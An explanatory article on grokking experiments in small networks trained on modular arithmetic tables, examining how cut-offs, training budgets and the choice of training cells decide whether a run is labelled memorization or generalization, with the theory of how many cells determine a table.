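# How the choice of training cells decides whether a network is said to memorize or generalize modular arithmetic

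## What does a grokking experiment measure, and how does it reach its verdict?

Modular arithmetic uses a fixed set of whole numbers that wraps around at the end, like the hours on a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. The number at which the count wraps is called the modulus, written p. An operation such as addition has only p × p possible pairs of inputs, so one grid can hold them all with their answers. Since the early 2020s, researchers have trained small neural networks on part of such a grid and tested them on the rest. Often the network fits the training part quickly, fails on the rest for a very long time, and then starts to get the rest right without any new data. Researchers call this late improvement grokking, and they use it to study when a network has memorized its examples and when it has learned a rule.

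The grid is an operation table, shown here for addition modulo 5 with nine of its 25 cells blank. The two inputs, or operands, are a (the row) and b (the column).

| a \ b | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | | 3 | 4 |
| **1** | | 2 | 3 | | 0 |
| **2** | 2 | | 4 | 0 | |
| **3** | | 4 | | 1 | 2 |
| **4** | 4 | 0 | | | 3 |

Anyone who knows the rule can fill in the blanks. Row 2, column 4 holds 1, because 2 + 4 = 6, which wraps round to 1. In an experiment, the network would train on the sixteen filled cells and be tested on the nine blanks, so the training fraction (α) would be 64%.

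### The original set-up

The experiment that gave grokking its name used a larger table, with modulus 97. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) wrote each cell as an equation of five tokens: first operand, operation sign, second operand, equals sign, answer. Each number had its own token, and each token had its own vector of adjustable values, which started out random. This symbol encoding gives the network no digits and no order, so nothing in its input shows that 4 is next to 5. To put the reader in the same position, Power and colleagues print one table in English, Hebrew and Greek letters, and they compare the task to a Sudoku.

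If a network receives numbers only as symbols, multiplication modulo 97 (leaving out 0) is the same task as addition modulo 96. The reason is easier to see modulo 5, where the powers of 2 run 1, 2, 4, 3, so multiplying two non-zero numbers amounts to adding their exponents modulo 4. Replacing each non-zero number by its exponent turns the multiplication table modulo 5 into the addition table modulo 4.

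The network was a tiny version of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It had two layers, a width of 128, four attention heads and about 400,000 parameters. For each run, the team picked a random share of the equations as the training set and held out the rest. Most later experiments use the same kind of random split.

Accuracy on the training cells is almost no evidence of whether such a network has found the rule. The network has 400,000 parameters and fewer than 10,000 equations to learn, so it has room to store every answer separately. Power and colleagues checked this by replacing up to 3,000 of the training answers with wrong ones, and every run still reached 100% accuracy on its training cells, reproducing the wrong answers too. The evidence therefore has to come from the held-out cells. A network that answers the training cells correctly has generalized if it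 also answers the held-out cells correctly, and memorized if it answers them badly. The baseline for held-out accuracy is chance: guessing among p possible answers succeeds one time in p, which is 20% modulo 5 and about 1% modulo 97.

### The division run

The paper's best-known run is on division modulo 97. Dividing x by y means finding the number that, multiplied by y, gives x modulo 97. Since y cannot be 0, the table has 97 × 96 = 9,312 cells. The network trained on half of them. Training accuracy was nearly perfect in fewer than 1,000 optimization steps, each of which slightly adjusts all the network's weights. Accuracy on the held-out half barely changed before step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to reach the same level.

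Power and colleagues chose the training settings for this run to make the delay stand out. Most of their experiments used the AdamW optimizer with weight decay and stopped after 100,000 steps. For this division run, they used Adam without weight decay and allowed a million steps.

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, so a weight stays large only if the gradient from the training cells keeps restoring it. This favours solutions that fit the training cells with small weights, and a single rule that covers the whole table usually needs less weight than thousands of separately stored answers.

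Weight decay seems to speed up grokking strongly, and some set-ups seem to require it, but not all do. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, report that their networks never grokked without weight decay or some other form of regularization (pressure towards simpler solutions). However, the division run did grok without weight decay, and Bertolotti and Cazzola (2026), in *A Survey on Grokking*, cite an experiment that produced grokking while the training recipe pushed the weights to grow.

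A network's weights can keep changing after training accuracy reaches 100%. Accuracy only counts whether the top-scoring answer is right, while training reduces the loss, a penalty that stays above zero as long as the network gives any probability to wrong answers. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from a run on addition modulo 97. Training accuracy reached 100% around epoch 1,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training cells). As the weights kept changing, the training loss fell roughly another tenfold, from about 0.002 to 0.0002, by the time held-out accuracy approached 99%.

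### The clock algorithm

Nanda and colleagues examined the inside of a grokked network, a one-layer transformer they had trained on 30% of the cells for addition modulo 113. They found a procedure that Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) later named the clock algorithm in *The Clock and the Pizza*. Each number a becomes an angle $w_k a$, with $w_k = 2\pi k/113$ for some whole number k, and the network stores the angle's cosine and sine, which give a point on a circle. The middle layers combine the points for a and b with the identities $\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y$ and $\sin(x+y) = \sin x\cos y + \cos x\sin y$ to get the point at angle $w_k(a+b)$. The last layer then gives every candidate answer c the score $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$. That score peaks at 1 when c equals a + b modulo 113, because full turns of the circle don't change the cosine. A single circle barely separates the right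 answer from some wrong ones. With k = 1, for example, the number next to the right answer scores 0.998. The trained network adds up the scores from five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and the five waves reinforce one another only at the right answer. As a check, the team deleted parts of the network's output. Deleting any one of the five frequencies raised the loss significantly, while deleting everything except the five lowered it by 70%.

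Other networks compute the answer differently. When Zhong and colleagues fixed the transformer's attention to a constant, the network averaged the two points instead of adding their angles, a procedure they call "pizza". They distinguished the two procedures by examining gradients and patterns in the output scores, which held-out accuracy doesn't capture.

### Cut-offs and step budgets

Bertolotti and Cazzola define a memorizing solution as one whose training loss matches that of the true function but whose loss over all possible inputs is much larger. To label an actual run, someone has to choose how much larger the loss must be and when to measure it.

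The usual labels come from Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, who sorted runs into four learning phases: comprehension, grokking, memorization and confusion. Tian and colleagues keep the names and assign them with these cut-offs:

| Phase | Final training accuracy | Final held-out accuracy | Held-out accuracy when training accuracy reaches 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
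| Comprehension | at least 95% | at least 95% | at least 50% |
| Grokking | at least 95% | at least 95% | below 50% |
| Memorization | at least 95% | below 95% | not used |
| Confusion | below 95% | below 95% | not used |

Comprehension and grokking both lead to the verdict "generalized", and the last column only shows whether the network generalized promptly or late. Memorization leads to the verdict "memorized". Confusion leads to neither verdict, because the network did not fit its training cells.

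In *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) describe how changing only the weight decay can produce all four outcomes. With too little weight decay, the network fits its training data but does not generalize. With more, it generalizes late. With more still, training and test loss fall together, and with too much, the network learns nothing.

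The memorization row includes both a run that ends at 1% on the held-out cells and a run that ends at 94% and is still climbing. What counts as "final" also depends on the step budget. The division run is a case of memorization if it stops at step 100,000, the limit Power and colleagues used for most of their experiments. If the same network continues to a million steps on the same task and split, the run is the most famous case of grokking in the literature.

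Other published cut-offs classify runs differently. Liu and colleagues require 90% held-out accuracy within 100,000 steps, so by their rule the division run is memorization however long it continues. They also separate comprehension from grokking by a delay of 1,000 steps, whereas Tian and colleagues use a held-out accuracy of 50% when training accuracy reaches the mark. A run whose held-out accuracy is 55% at that point and then rises slowly for another 50,000 steps counts as comprehension under Tian's rule and grokking under Liu's. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) sets the marks at 99% for training accuracy and 98% for held-out accuracy, and treats any delay above zero as grokking. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) separates grokking from early generalization with a step threshold chosen after seeing the results, in a gap between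 two clear clusters of runs. That is defensible for its data, but the threshold could not be carried over to another experiment.

Most of these disagreements concern the boundary between two kinds of generalization. The training budget matters more, because it can decide whether a network is said to have generalized or memorized. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) trained the same two-layer network on addition modulo 97 five times, using the same 20% of the table and changing only the random seed. Four runs reached 99% held-out accuracy, at steps 22,000, 28,000, 34,000 and 212,000. The fifth had not reached it when training ended at step 400,000. With a budget of 25,000 steps, one run would have been classified as generalizing and four as memorizing. With 100,000 steps, the split would have been three and two. We can't tell from the data whether the fifth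 run would have reached 99% with more training.

They label such a run "did not grok", which is more careful than "memorized" but combines two of the four phases. All five runs of a four-layer version also got this label, and the results list no step at which even their training accuracy reached 99%. In a later experiment with the same settings, Manir and Rupa trace the failure to weight decay so strong that the network could not memorize. The four-layer runs therefore probably belong to the confusion phase.

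Training for longer can also count against the network. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), a one-layer transformer on modular addition groks, but its held-out accuracy falls again late in training. This run would still count as generalizing if the verdict depended on when accuracy first crossed the threshold, but not if it depended on final accuracy.

The label can also change well after a network starts to learn a general algorithm. In their modulo-113 run, Nanda and colleagues traced the clock algorithm forming between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, while test loss stayed flat. Test loss fell sharply only afterwards, as weight decay removed the memorized answers. Anyone who stopped at epoch 9,000 would have reported a memorizer, which is correct under the accuracy rule, even though the generalizing mechanism was already largely in place.

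### What the experimenter chooses

A careful paper states its cut-offs and its budget. Three further choices sit in the data itself, and readers tend to pass over them.

The result depends partly on how many cells the network trains on. In *Exploring Grokking* (2024), a transformer trained on 30% of the addition table modulo 97 fits its training cells after about 200 steps but doesn't fit the held-out cells until step 9,100. When it trains on 75% of the table, the two accuracies rise almost together.

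Another choice is which cells to train on. In the table modulo 5 above, seven of the nine blanks have a filled mirror image. For example, the cell for 1 + 3 is blank, but the one for 3 + 1 is filled. A network that treats the two orders alike gets those seven right just by memorizing the filled cells. This seems to have happened in the experiment of Manir and Rupa, whose two-layer network first adds the vectors of its two operands and so cannot distinguish (a, b) from (b, a). They describe its accuracy before grokking, about 19.9%, as near chance, but chance is 1%. With a random 20% of the table in training, about 19.8% of the held-out cells have their mirror image among the training cells, so such a network would score almost exactly what they measured if it had only memorized.

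The third choice is the modulus, which has no agreed value. Liu and colleagues trained their transformer modulo 53, Zhong and colleagues used 59, Pearce and colleagues used 67, and Nanda and colleagues mostly used 113. A training fraction of 30% is about 840 cells in the smallest of these tables and about 3,830 in the largest.

These choices matter to anyone who cites such networks as examples of learned algorithms. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI systems, states that analysis of grokked networks "recovers the learned algorithm". There is good evidence for this in the networks of Nanda and colleagues, who read the procedure out of the weights, tested it by deletion, and found broadly the same structure at other prime moduli and training fractions. Many other claims that a network has generalized rest only on held-out accuracy, which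 depends on the choice of held-out cells. When Tian and colleagues kept the network, the training recipe and the number of training cells fixed and changed only which half of the table they trained on, the late rise in accuracy did not occur.

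## How does the fraction of the table used for training change the verdict?

With a random split, the experimenter sets the training fraction α and picks the cells at random. As α falls, held-out accuracy rises later in training, and below some α it doesn't rise before training stops. A run below that point may fail because the network would go on memorizing however long it trained, or because it needed more steps, so the point may not be the border between memorizing and generalizing.

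### How quickly the training time grows

Power and colleagues measured the growth on a table larger than their modular ones, that of the group S5. This group consists of the 120 ways to reorder five objects, and its operation applies one reordering after another, so the table has 120 × 120 = 14,400 cells. At each α they trained seven networks for up to 500,000 steps and noted when held-out accuracy first reached 99%. Between 25% and 30% of the table, each one-point cut in α raised the median time by 40 to 50%, which compounds to a five- to eightfold increase over the five points. The networks still ended at 100% held-out accuracy, so within this range a smaller training set delayed generalization without lowering final accuracy. The networks fit the training cells in 1,000 to 10,000 steps throughout, and if anything this time fell as the training set shrank.

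Any fixed training budget will make a curve like this seem to have a threshold, even though it has none. If the rate of 40 to 50% per point held at smaller α, ten times the budget would lower the smallest workable α by only about six or seven points. Two laboratories with very different budgets could therefore report fairly similar thresholds, and each could mistake its threshold for a property of the task.

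Power and colleagues also fixed the budget at 100,000 steps and plotted the best held-out accuracy against α for a range of operations. Networks needed less data to generalize on operations that give the same result in either order, such as x + y and x² + y², than on closely related operations that don't, such as x − y. They suspect this is partly because a transformer can treat the two operands alike just by ignoring their positions. Because the curves show each run's best accuracy rather than its final accuracy, a network that generalized and then lost the ability would count as a success.

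These curves depended heavily on the training recipe. On S5, a network trained with weight decay needed less than half as many cells to generalize as it did with most of the other changes tested. The networks generalized only when the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) was within a range of about one order of magnitude.

### Why more cells favour the general rule

None of this explains why the number of training cells still matters once a network has fitted them. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, proposed an answer based on how large the weights must be for each kind of solution.

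They treat the network as a mixture of two circuits, meaning internal mechanisms that turn an input into scores for the possible answers. One circuit has memorized the training cells and the other computes the general rule. Both get every training cell right. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{fit}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where θ is the list of all the weights, ‖θ‖ is their overall size, and λ is the strength of weight decay. Once every training answer is right, the first term can still fall if the scores for the right answers rise. Higher scores take larger weights, though, and the second term charges for those. Varma and colleagues call a circuit more efficient if it gets the same scores from smaller weights. Shifting weight into the more efficient circuit lowers the total loss, so gradient descent gradually does this.

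Adding a cell to the training set requires no change to the general circuit, which already gives the correct answer for it. The memorizing circuit almost certainly gets the new cell wrong and needs extra weight to store it. The memorizing circuit therefore needs more weight as the number of training cells, D, grows, while the general circuit does not.

Suppose, for illustration, that a network needs 2,000 units of weight to implement the rule at a given level of confidence, and one unit to store each training cell. Memorizing then takes a quarter as much weight as the rule with 500 training cells, and twice as much with 4,000. The two take equal weight at 2,000 cells, which is the critical dataset size, $D_{\text{crit}}$.

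This determines which circuit dominates in the end, but a delay occurs only if the general circuit also forms more slowly than the memorizing one. Varma and colleagues tested this reasoning in a small simulation that replaced the circuits with two fixed lookup tables, each with an adjustable strength. When the general table was more efficient but slower to strengthen, test loss fell late. Test loss fell immediately when both tables strengthened at the same speed, and it never fell when the general table was less efficient.

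They then measured how large the weights must be to reach a given score, using one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113. To measure this for memorization, they trained networks on random answers, which can only be memorized. For the rule, they used networks that had trained on large parts of the table and drew over 95% of their output from the clock algorithm's waves. The memorizing networks needed larger weights as D grew, but the generalizing networks did not. The spread between random seeds was wide, perhaps because networks settle on different sets of frequencies and some sets need smaller weights than others. If so, $D_{\text{crit}}$ varies from run to run, and any single figure for it is a typical value.

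Weight decay penalizes both circuits at the same rate, so changing its strength shouldn't move $D_{\text{crit}}$, as long as it stays above zero. Yet Power and colleagues found that weight decay more than halves the data needed. I think the two results are compatible, because Power and colleagues compared runs with weight decay to runs without it, and they stopped at 100,000 steps. Their comparison therefore doesn't separate where a network would end up from how fast it gets there.

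### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

If this account is right, a network that has already learned the general rule should lose it when its training set shrinks below $D_{\text{crit}}$, even if every training example is correct. Varma and colleagues predicted this effect, which they called ungrokking, before testing for it. They trained networks on the whole table modulo 113, then continued training them on a random subset of its cells. Final test accuracy dropped from high to near zero over a narrow range of subset sizes. The curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided, as predicted, and they found the same pattern on other tasks.

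Ungrokking is also the best way so far to tell whether a network cannot learn the rule or just has not learned it yet. A network that starts from random weights and fails for a million steps might succeed in the next million. If a network starts with a working rule and drifts away from it, the training recipe pushes away from the rule at that training-set size, and more of the same training is unlikely to bring the rule back. This inference assumes that training leads to the same end from both starting points, which nobody has proved.

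Close to $D_{\text{crit}}$ the two circuits are about equally efficient, and the theory doesn't predict whether a network will settle on one of them or on a blend. The team trained 200 networks from scratch, ten at each of 20 training-set sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 cells (12% to 16% of the table). At least six ended with middling test accuracy, which they reached long after fitting the training cells. The team called this semi-grokking, and the example they plot ended at 83%. Under the 95% cut-off that Tian and colleagues use, that run would count as memorization.

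Six runs in 200 are weak evidence for a stable blend. Many of the other runs stayed at partial accuracy for millions of epochs before they generalized fully, sometimes in several jumps. Varma and colleagues guess that with more training, many of the semi-grokked runs would have generalized fully, and many of the runs that failed to generalize would have done so at least partly.

They also acknowledge two gaps. The account depends on weight decay, yet the division run grokked without any. They suspect that gradient descent by itself also favors efficient solutions. The account also doesn't explain why the time to generalize climbs so steeply as the training set shrinks. It predicts the final result of training, but most experimenters see only the result at the point where they stopped.

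### The same table, different thresholds

Since the threshold depends on the relative efficiency of two circuits, it should change with the network that learns them. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, varied the width of a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113. A network of width 64 reached near-perfect held-out accuracy with about 3,000 training cells, and one of width 32 needed about 4,000.

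In the example runs with 3,000 training cells, the network of width 64 grokked and the one of width 32 stalled at partial accuracy. The network of width 8 was too small to store all its training cells. It memorized some of them first, then improved on the training and held-out cells together, because learning part of the rule was the only way left to lower its loss.

Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, used the same modulus and a network similar to that of Varma and colleagues. The results for modulus 113, where the full table has 12,769 cells, line up like this:

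| Experiment | Training cells | Share of table | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 1,000 and 1,500 | 8% and 12% | Held-out accuracy below 50% |
| Varma and colleagues | 1,500 to 2,050 | 12% to 16% | Mixed, with many runs partial for millions of epochs |
| Zhu and colleagues | About 2,000 | 16% | About 100% after roughly 3,500 steps |
| Huang and colleagues, width 64 | About 3,000 | 23% | Near-perfect on average |
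| Huang and colleagues, width 32 | About 4,000 | 31% | Near-perfect on average |

Part of the spread comes from the definitions. Varma and colleagues define the critical size as the point where the two circuits are equally efficient, and they looked for semi-grokking slightly above it. Huang and colleagues define it as the point where accuracy becomes nearly perfect, so their semi-grokking range lies below it, between 2,000 and 3,000 cells for width 64. They also average over 11 seeds, so an average of 60% can include some runs that generalized completely and others that didn't generalize at all. The rest of the spread presumably comes from the training recipes. At about 2,000 cells, one recipe took a few thousand steps and another left many runs stuck for millions of epochs.

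The effect of network size may not carry over to other tasks. When Zhu and colleagues trained networks to classify film reviews as positive or negative, larger networks needed more data, the opposite of what Huang and colleagues found for addition. The training setup also differed, because Zhu and colleagues scaled up the initial weights tenfold and used weak weight decay to get grokking on the reviews.

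### A race between two speeds

*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) fixes α at one half on modular division and measures two training times for each network size. The first is the number of epochs until held-out accuracy reaches 99%. The second is the number of epochs the same network takes to fit random answers containing as much information as the real training set, which isolates memorizing. In small networks, memorizing is slower, and held-out accuracy rises along with training accuracy. In larger networks, memorizing is faster, and held-out accuracy rises after a delay. Across ten prime moduli, the size at which the two times cross had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the size at which every run showed a delay, though the delay appeared at about 32% fewer parameters than the crossing predicted.

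This confirms one of the assumptions of Varma and colleagues, that grokking requires the general solution to form more slowly than the memorized one. It also changes the account of Huang and colleagues, who expected a network to grok once it had room to store its training set and enough cells to favour the rule. The 2026 paper estimates that its networks can store about 0.785 bits per parameter, so roughly 55,000 parameters would be enough to memorize half of the division table modulo 113. But networks with capacity well above what their training sets required still generalized with no delay, so gradient descent does not always memorize first when a network has room to do so.

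The paper does agree with Huang and colleagues that a larger network helps. In its fitted law, doubling the number of parameters cuts the time to generalize by slightly more than half. The law would need new constants for each recipe, and the tests on deeper networks and on different initial weights were inconclusive.

### Twenty per cent of the table modulo 97

The strongest evidence that the training recipe matters comes from Manir and Rupa, who used the same 1,882 training cells, 20% of the addition table modulo 97, in every experiment. Differences between their runs therefore can't be due to the training data.

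A one-layer transformer and a plain feed-forward network with four layers of width 512 both generalized with all five seeds, the transformer between steps 32,000 and 80,000 and the feed-forward network between steps 42,000 and 56,000. The four-layer network that failed in all five runs had half that width, a third of the learning rate and four times the weight decay. When its activation function (the simple non-linear step between layers) was changed from GELU to ReLU, two of five runs generalized, and with tanh three did. With the settings that had worked, tanh generalized in only two runs, fewer than either of the other functions.

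Whether 20% of the table is enough therefore depends on settings unrelated to arithmetic. A random 20% of the cells includes at least one cell from about 36% of the mirror pairs, (a, b) and (b, a). This helps the feed-forward network, which ignores the order of its operands, but it doesn't explain all the successes, because the transformer receives the operands' positions and also succeeded.

Manir and Rupa conclude that grokking occurs only within a narrow band of weight decay, while Varma and colleagues found that the strength of weight decay made no difference to the end point. These findings need not conflict, because Varma and colleagues' theory compares two circuits that both fit the training cells. The comparison doesn't apply if weight decay is so strong that the network can't fit those cells, and if it is very weak, the network may run out of steps before reaching that end point.

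### When nearly the whole table is not enough

A high α usually removes these problems, but not always. Power and colleagues found that networks trained on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 never generalized within the training budget, even with 95% of the table, or about 8,900 cells. They describe these networks as having memorized the data without finding any real pattern.

There are at least three possible reasons. The network may be unable to represent the rule, it may need more than 100,000 steps to learn it, or the rule may require larger weights than storing 8,900 answers does. Varma and colleagues allow for this last case, noting that if there are few possible inputs, even the full table may be too small for the general circuit to be more efficient than memorization. Ungrokking can't distinguish these explanations because it requires a network that has already learned the rule.

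In a newer experiment, Wang, Gong and colleagues (*From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs*, 2026) withheld 16 of 124 cells and report accuracy near zero on them. This looks even more damning, but the set-up is unusual enough that the number needs explanation.

Their networks start from a number modulo 31 and apply a chain of operations to it, chosen from four, one of which doubles the number. A state–action pair is a number together with the operation applied to it, so the table has 31 rows and 4 columns. The team withheld 16 pairs by removing every training sequence that used one of them, which left 108 cells, or 87% of the table, for training.

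The networks are mixtures of experts, in which a router picks one of several sub-networks for each input. The paper is mainly about whether an expert carries out a particular operation. The near-zero figure comes from tests that force the choice of expert. Networks trained for these tests produced the right next number every time on pairs they had seen and 0.2% of the time on withheld pairs, where guessing would give about 3%.

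The result is much the same on ordinary test sequences, which are closer to the usual measure of held-out accuracy. Networks without the extra training made no errors on sequences that avoided the withheld pairs, and got 97% to 98% of the others wrong. One wrong step normally makes the final answer wrong, so this figure slightly overstates the error rate on single cells.

Separate networks trained on all 124 pairs with the forced-choice objective answered the same 16 pairs correctly every time, so the architecture can get them right. Wang and colleagues tried wider or deeper networks, more training sequences and longer training, but none reliably helped. Withholding only four pairs, which leaves 97% of the table for training, gave 0% accuracy in two runs and 13% in a third.

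The circuit-efficiency account suggests why such a high share might not help. On that account the number of cells matters, and a network can store 108 answers very easily. Training on thousands of sequences repeats those cells without adding new ones. The shape of the table probably matters too. In an addition table modulo 31, each number is an operand in 61 cells. Here each number is the input in only four, so a network that has never seen 7 doubled has few other cells from which to learn about 7. Wang and colleagues say only that their results are consistent with memorization of the seen pairs, and that they don't identify how the networks work internally.

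The experiment also does not show that the networks could never fill in the missing cells. Its largest configuration trained for 12,000 steps, and none of Manir and Rupa's successful runs had generalized that early. More steps would help only if the 108 remaining cells contain enough information to work out the other 16.

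## What must the training cells contain before the missing ones can be worked out?

Anyone can check on paper, without training a network, whether a set of training cells contains enough information to work out the missing ones.

Whether the missing cells can be worked out depends on which completed tables count as possible. The addition table modulo 5 at the start has nine blanks. If each blank can hold any of the five answers, there are 5⁹ = 1,953,125 ways to fill them, and all of these fit the sixteen filled cells equally well.

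Any preference for the correct completion therefore comes from the learner, the procedure that completes the table from the training cells. The learner's assumptions determine which tables it treats as possible. In *Teaching dimension, VC dimension and critical sets for Latin squares*, Hatami and Qian (2016) call a set of cells a teaching set if it fits exactly one of the possible tables. If the learner rules out more tables, the smallest teaching set for a remaining table can shrink but not grow. A learner that treats every table as possible needs all p² cells, because each blank could hold any of the p answers.

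### One of each answer per row and column

Addition tables have a regularity that is visible without any arithmetic: each answer occurs exactly once in every row and once in every column. A grid with this property is called a Latin square, and a finished Sudoku is an example. Suppose the learner's list contains all the Latin squares of the right size. Six cells are then enough for the table modulo 5, if they are these six:

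| a \ b | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | | | |
| **1** | 1 | | | | |
| **2** | | | | | |
| **3** | | | | | 2 |
| **4** | | | | 2 | 3 |

*A counting proof for the smallest critical set in a Latin square* (Bean, 2026) works out the missing cells one at a time. The top right cell must be 4, because 0 and 1 are already in its row and 2 and 3 are in its column. The cell to its left must be 3, because 0, 1 and 4 are in its row and 2 is in its column. The last blank in that row is then 2. The blanks in the second row, filled from right to left, must be 0, 4, 3 and 2, and the remaining rows follow in the same way.

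Bean also proves that no smaller set is enough. If an n × n grid has fewer than n²/4 cells filled (rounding down), the number of ways to complete it as a Latin square is always even, so it can never be exactly one. For addition tables, two corner triangles like the ones above always reach this minimum, which is 12 cells modulo 7, 2,352 modulo 97 and 3,192 modulo 113. The proof is in a new preprint, and Bean discloses that AI systems generated much of it under his direction. The AI systems also checked the claim by computer, exhaustively for sizes 3 to 5 and on random cases for 6 and 7. Hatami and Qian credit Bate and van Rees with an older proof of the same minimum for sets that let a solver fill the grid one forced cell at a time, as in the example.

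A set with more cells than the minimum can still fail to determine the table if it contains the wrong ones. Hatami and Mahmoodian's *A lower bound for the size of the largest critical sets in Latin squares* describes a set of (n² − n)/2 cells of the addition table, found by the statistician John Nelder, that determines the whole table but no longer does if any cell is removed. Modulo 5, that set has ten cells, so removing one leaves nine that don't determine the table, even though nine is three more than Bean's minimum.

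Grokked networks don't rely on the Latin property alone. Manir and Rupa's networks generalized from 1,882 cells modulo 97, but a learner using only that property would need at least 2,352 well-chosen ones. The networks of Zhu and colleagues generalized from about 2,000 cells modulo 113, where the minimum is 3,192. When a random 20% of the table modulo 97 is filled, a blank cell has about 19 filled cells in its row and 19 in its column, which together rule out at most 39 or so of the 97 answers. Even a network that treats a + b and b + a alike could rule out only about 70. Grokked networks need a much narrower assumption to get 99% of the missing cells right.

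### When the number vectors add

Liu and colleagues found one candidate answer in a simplified network. The network gives each number i a trainable vector $E_i$, adds the two operands' vectors, and passes the sum to a decoder, which turns it into an answer. As in Manir and Rupa's two-layer network, the order of the operands makes no difference.

Suppose two training cells, (i, j) and (m, n), have the same answer. The decoder then has to produce that answer from both sums. If it never produces the same output from two different sums, the sums must be equal:

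$$E_i + E_j = E_m + E_n.$$

Liu and colleagues call this a parallelogram because the four vectors are then its corners. Such equations can be added and subtracted, so the training cells can imply equations for cells outside the training set. If a missing cell's sum equals a training cell's sum, the decoder gives both the same answer.

Here is an example modulo 5, with seven training cells:

0 + 1 = 1, 0 + 2 = 2, 1 + 1 = 2, 0 + 3 = 3, 0 + 4 = 4, 1 + 3 = 4, 2 + 2 = 4.

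The two cells with answer 2 give $E_0 + E_2 = 2E_1$. Two of the cells with answer 4 give $E_1 + E_3 = 2E_2$. Adding these equations and cancelling $E_1 + E_2$ from both sides leaves

$$E_0 + E_3 = E_1 + E_2.$$

The training cell 0 + 3 has answer 3, so the missing cell 1 + 2 has answer 3 too.

The missing cell 3 + 3 is different because the seven training cells don't imply its correct answer, 1. Together with $E_0 + E_4 = 2E_2$, the equations imply that the numbers are evenly spaced, so $E_k = E_0 + kd$ for some step d. The training sums lie one, two, three and four steps beyond $2E_0$, and the sum for 3 + 3 lies six steps beyond it. That matches a training sum only if five steps lead back to the start, which the seven cells don't establish. All seven have the same answers in the addition tables modulo 6, where 3 + 3 is 0, and modulo 7, where it is 6.

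One more training cell, 2 + 4 = 1, shows that five steps lead back to the start. Its sum lies six steps out and has the same answer as 0 + 1, which lies one step out. It follows that 3 + 3 = 1. The original seven cells are enough without it if the learner also assumes that exactly five answers exist and that all of them occur. Sums in this table lie between zero and eight steps out, and those nine positions give exactly five answers only if five steps lead back to the start.

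Because the table wraps round, five equal steps must return to the start. If each step adds the same vector, this can happen only when the vector is zero, which would put all the numbers in the same place. Placing the numbers on a circle avoids this, because five steps of 72 degrees make a full turn. The clock algorithm represents numbers this way and adds their angles.

The simplified network of Liu and colleagues also puts the numbers on a circle when it learns modular addition, but it adds the points rather than their angles. The sum of two points on a circle lies at their average angle, and its distance from the centre depends on how far apart they are. Cells with the same answer therefore have sums on the same line through the centre, but those sums can differ. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of a parallelogram is too strict for this case, and suggest measuring distance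 by what the decoder treats as the same.

A learner that adds angles needs at least 2p − 1 cells to determine the whole table modulo p, or 193 cells modulo 97. Each cell gives one equation, linking the positions of two numbers to the position of their answer. Modulo 5 there are ten positions to find, five for numbers and five for answers. Turning all the numbers by the same angle doesn't change the learner's answers, so one position stays free, and the other nine need at least nine equations. Adding 2 + 4 = 1 and 0 + 0 = 0 to the seven cells above makes nine, which determine the table. For any modulus p, rows 0 and 1 determine the table with exactly 2p − 1 cells, counting 0 + 1 and 1 + 0 as one cell.

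### What trained networks do with these equations

The equations describe an ideal decoder. Liu and colleagues measured how close trained networks came to it with the representation quality index,

$$\text{RQI} = \frac{|P(R)|}{|P_0|}.$$

Here $P_0$ is the set of all parallelograms that correct addition allows, and $P(R)$ is the set of those that the trained vectors $R$ form, within a small tolerance. The index is 1 for vectors evenly spaced along a line and about 0 for random vectors. For addition of the numbers 0 to 3 without wrapping, $P_0$ contains only three parallelograms: $E_0 + E_2 = 2E_1$, $E_0 + E_3 = E_1 + E_2$ and $E_1 + E_3 = 2E_2$. Any two imply the third, so the index can only be 0, 1/3 or 1.

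They then used the trained vectors to predict accuracy on ordinary addition of the numbers 0 to 9, which has 55 cells if a + b and b + a count once. They counted the training cells, added every held-out cell whose two vectors had the same sum as those of a training cell, and divided by 55. The prediction closely matched the measured accuracy over the whole range of training fractions. These networks had one-dimensional vectors and a built-in addition step, so they had few other ways to get a held-out cell right.

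This prediction requires a trained network. Liu and colleagues also made a prediction from the training cells alone, by working out which parallelograms an ideal network would form, but it was much less accurate. It was an upper limit that the trained networks stayed below, usually by a wide margin, even though their training included several measures to help the vectors organize.

In the smallest case, the numbers 0 to 3, networks were trained on six cells that imply all three parallelograms. The networks ended up with every arrangement the theory allows, including ones that lacked some of the implied parallelograms. The results were better when the number vectors learned faster than the decoder. A network can fit its training cells without satisfying the equations because a flexible decoder can learn to give the same answer at two unrelated places, and the loss on the training cells doesn't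 penalize that.

The RQI can also underestimate how well a network generalizes. When Liu and colleagues tested networks on the six ways of reordering three objects, with matrices in place of vectors, measured accuracy was at least as high as the accuracy predicted from the RQI. They conclude that the networks had some way of generalizing that the RQI doesn't capture. They also note that vectors with many dimensions could be evenly spaced in one dimension and random in the others. A decoder that used only the evenly spaced dimension would generalize well even with an RQI near 0.

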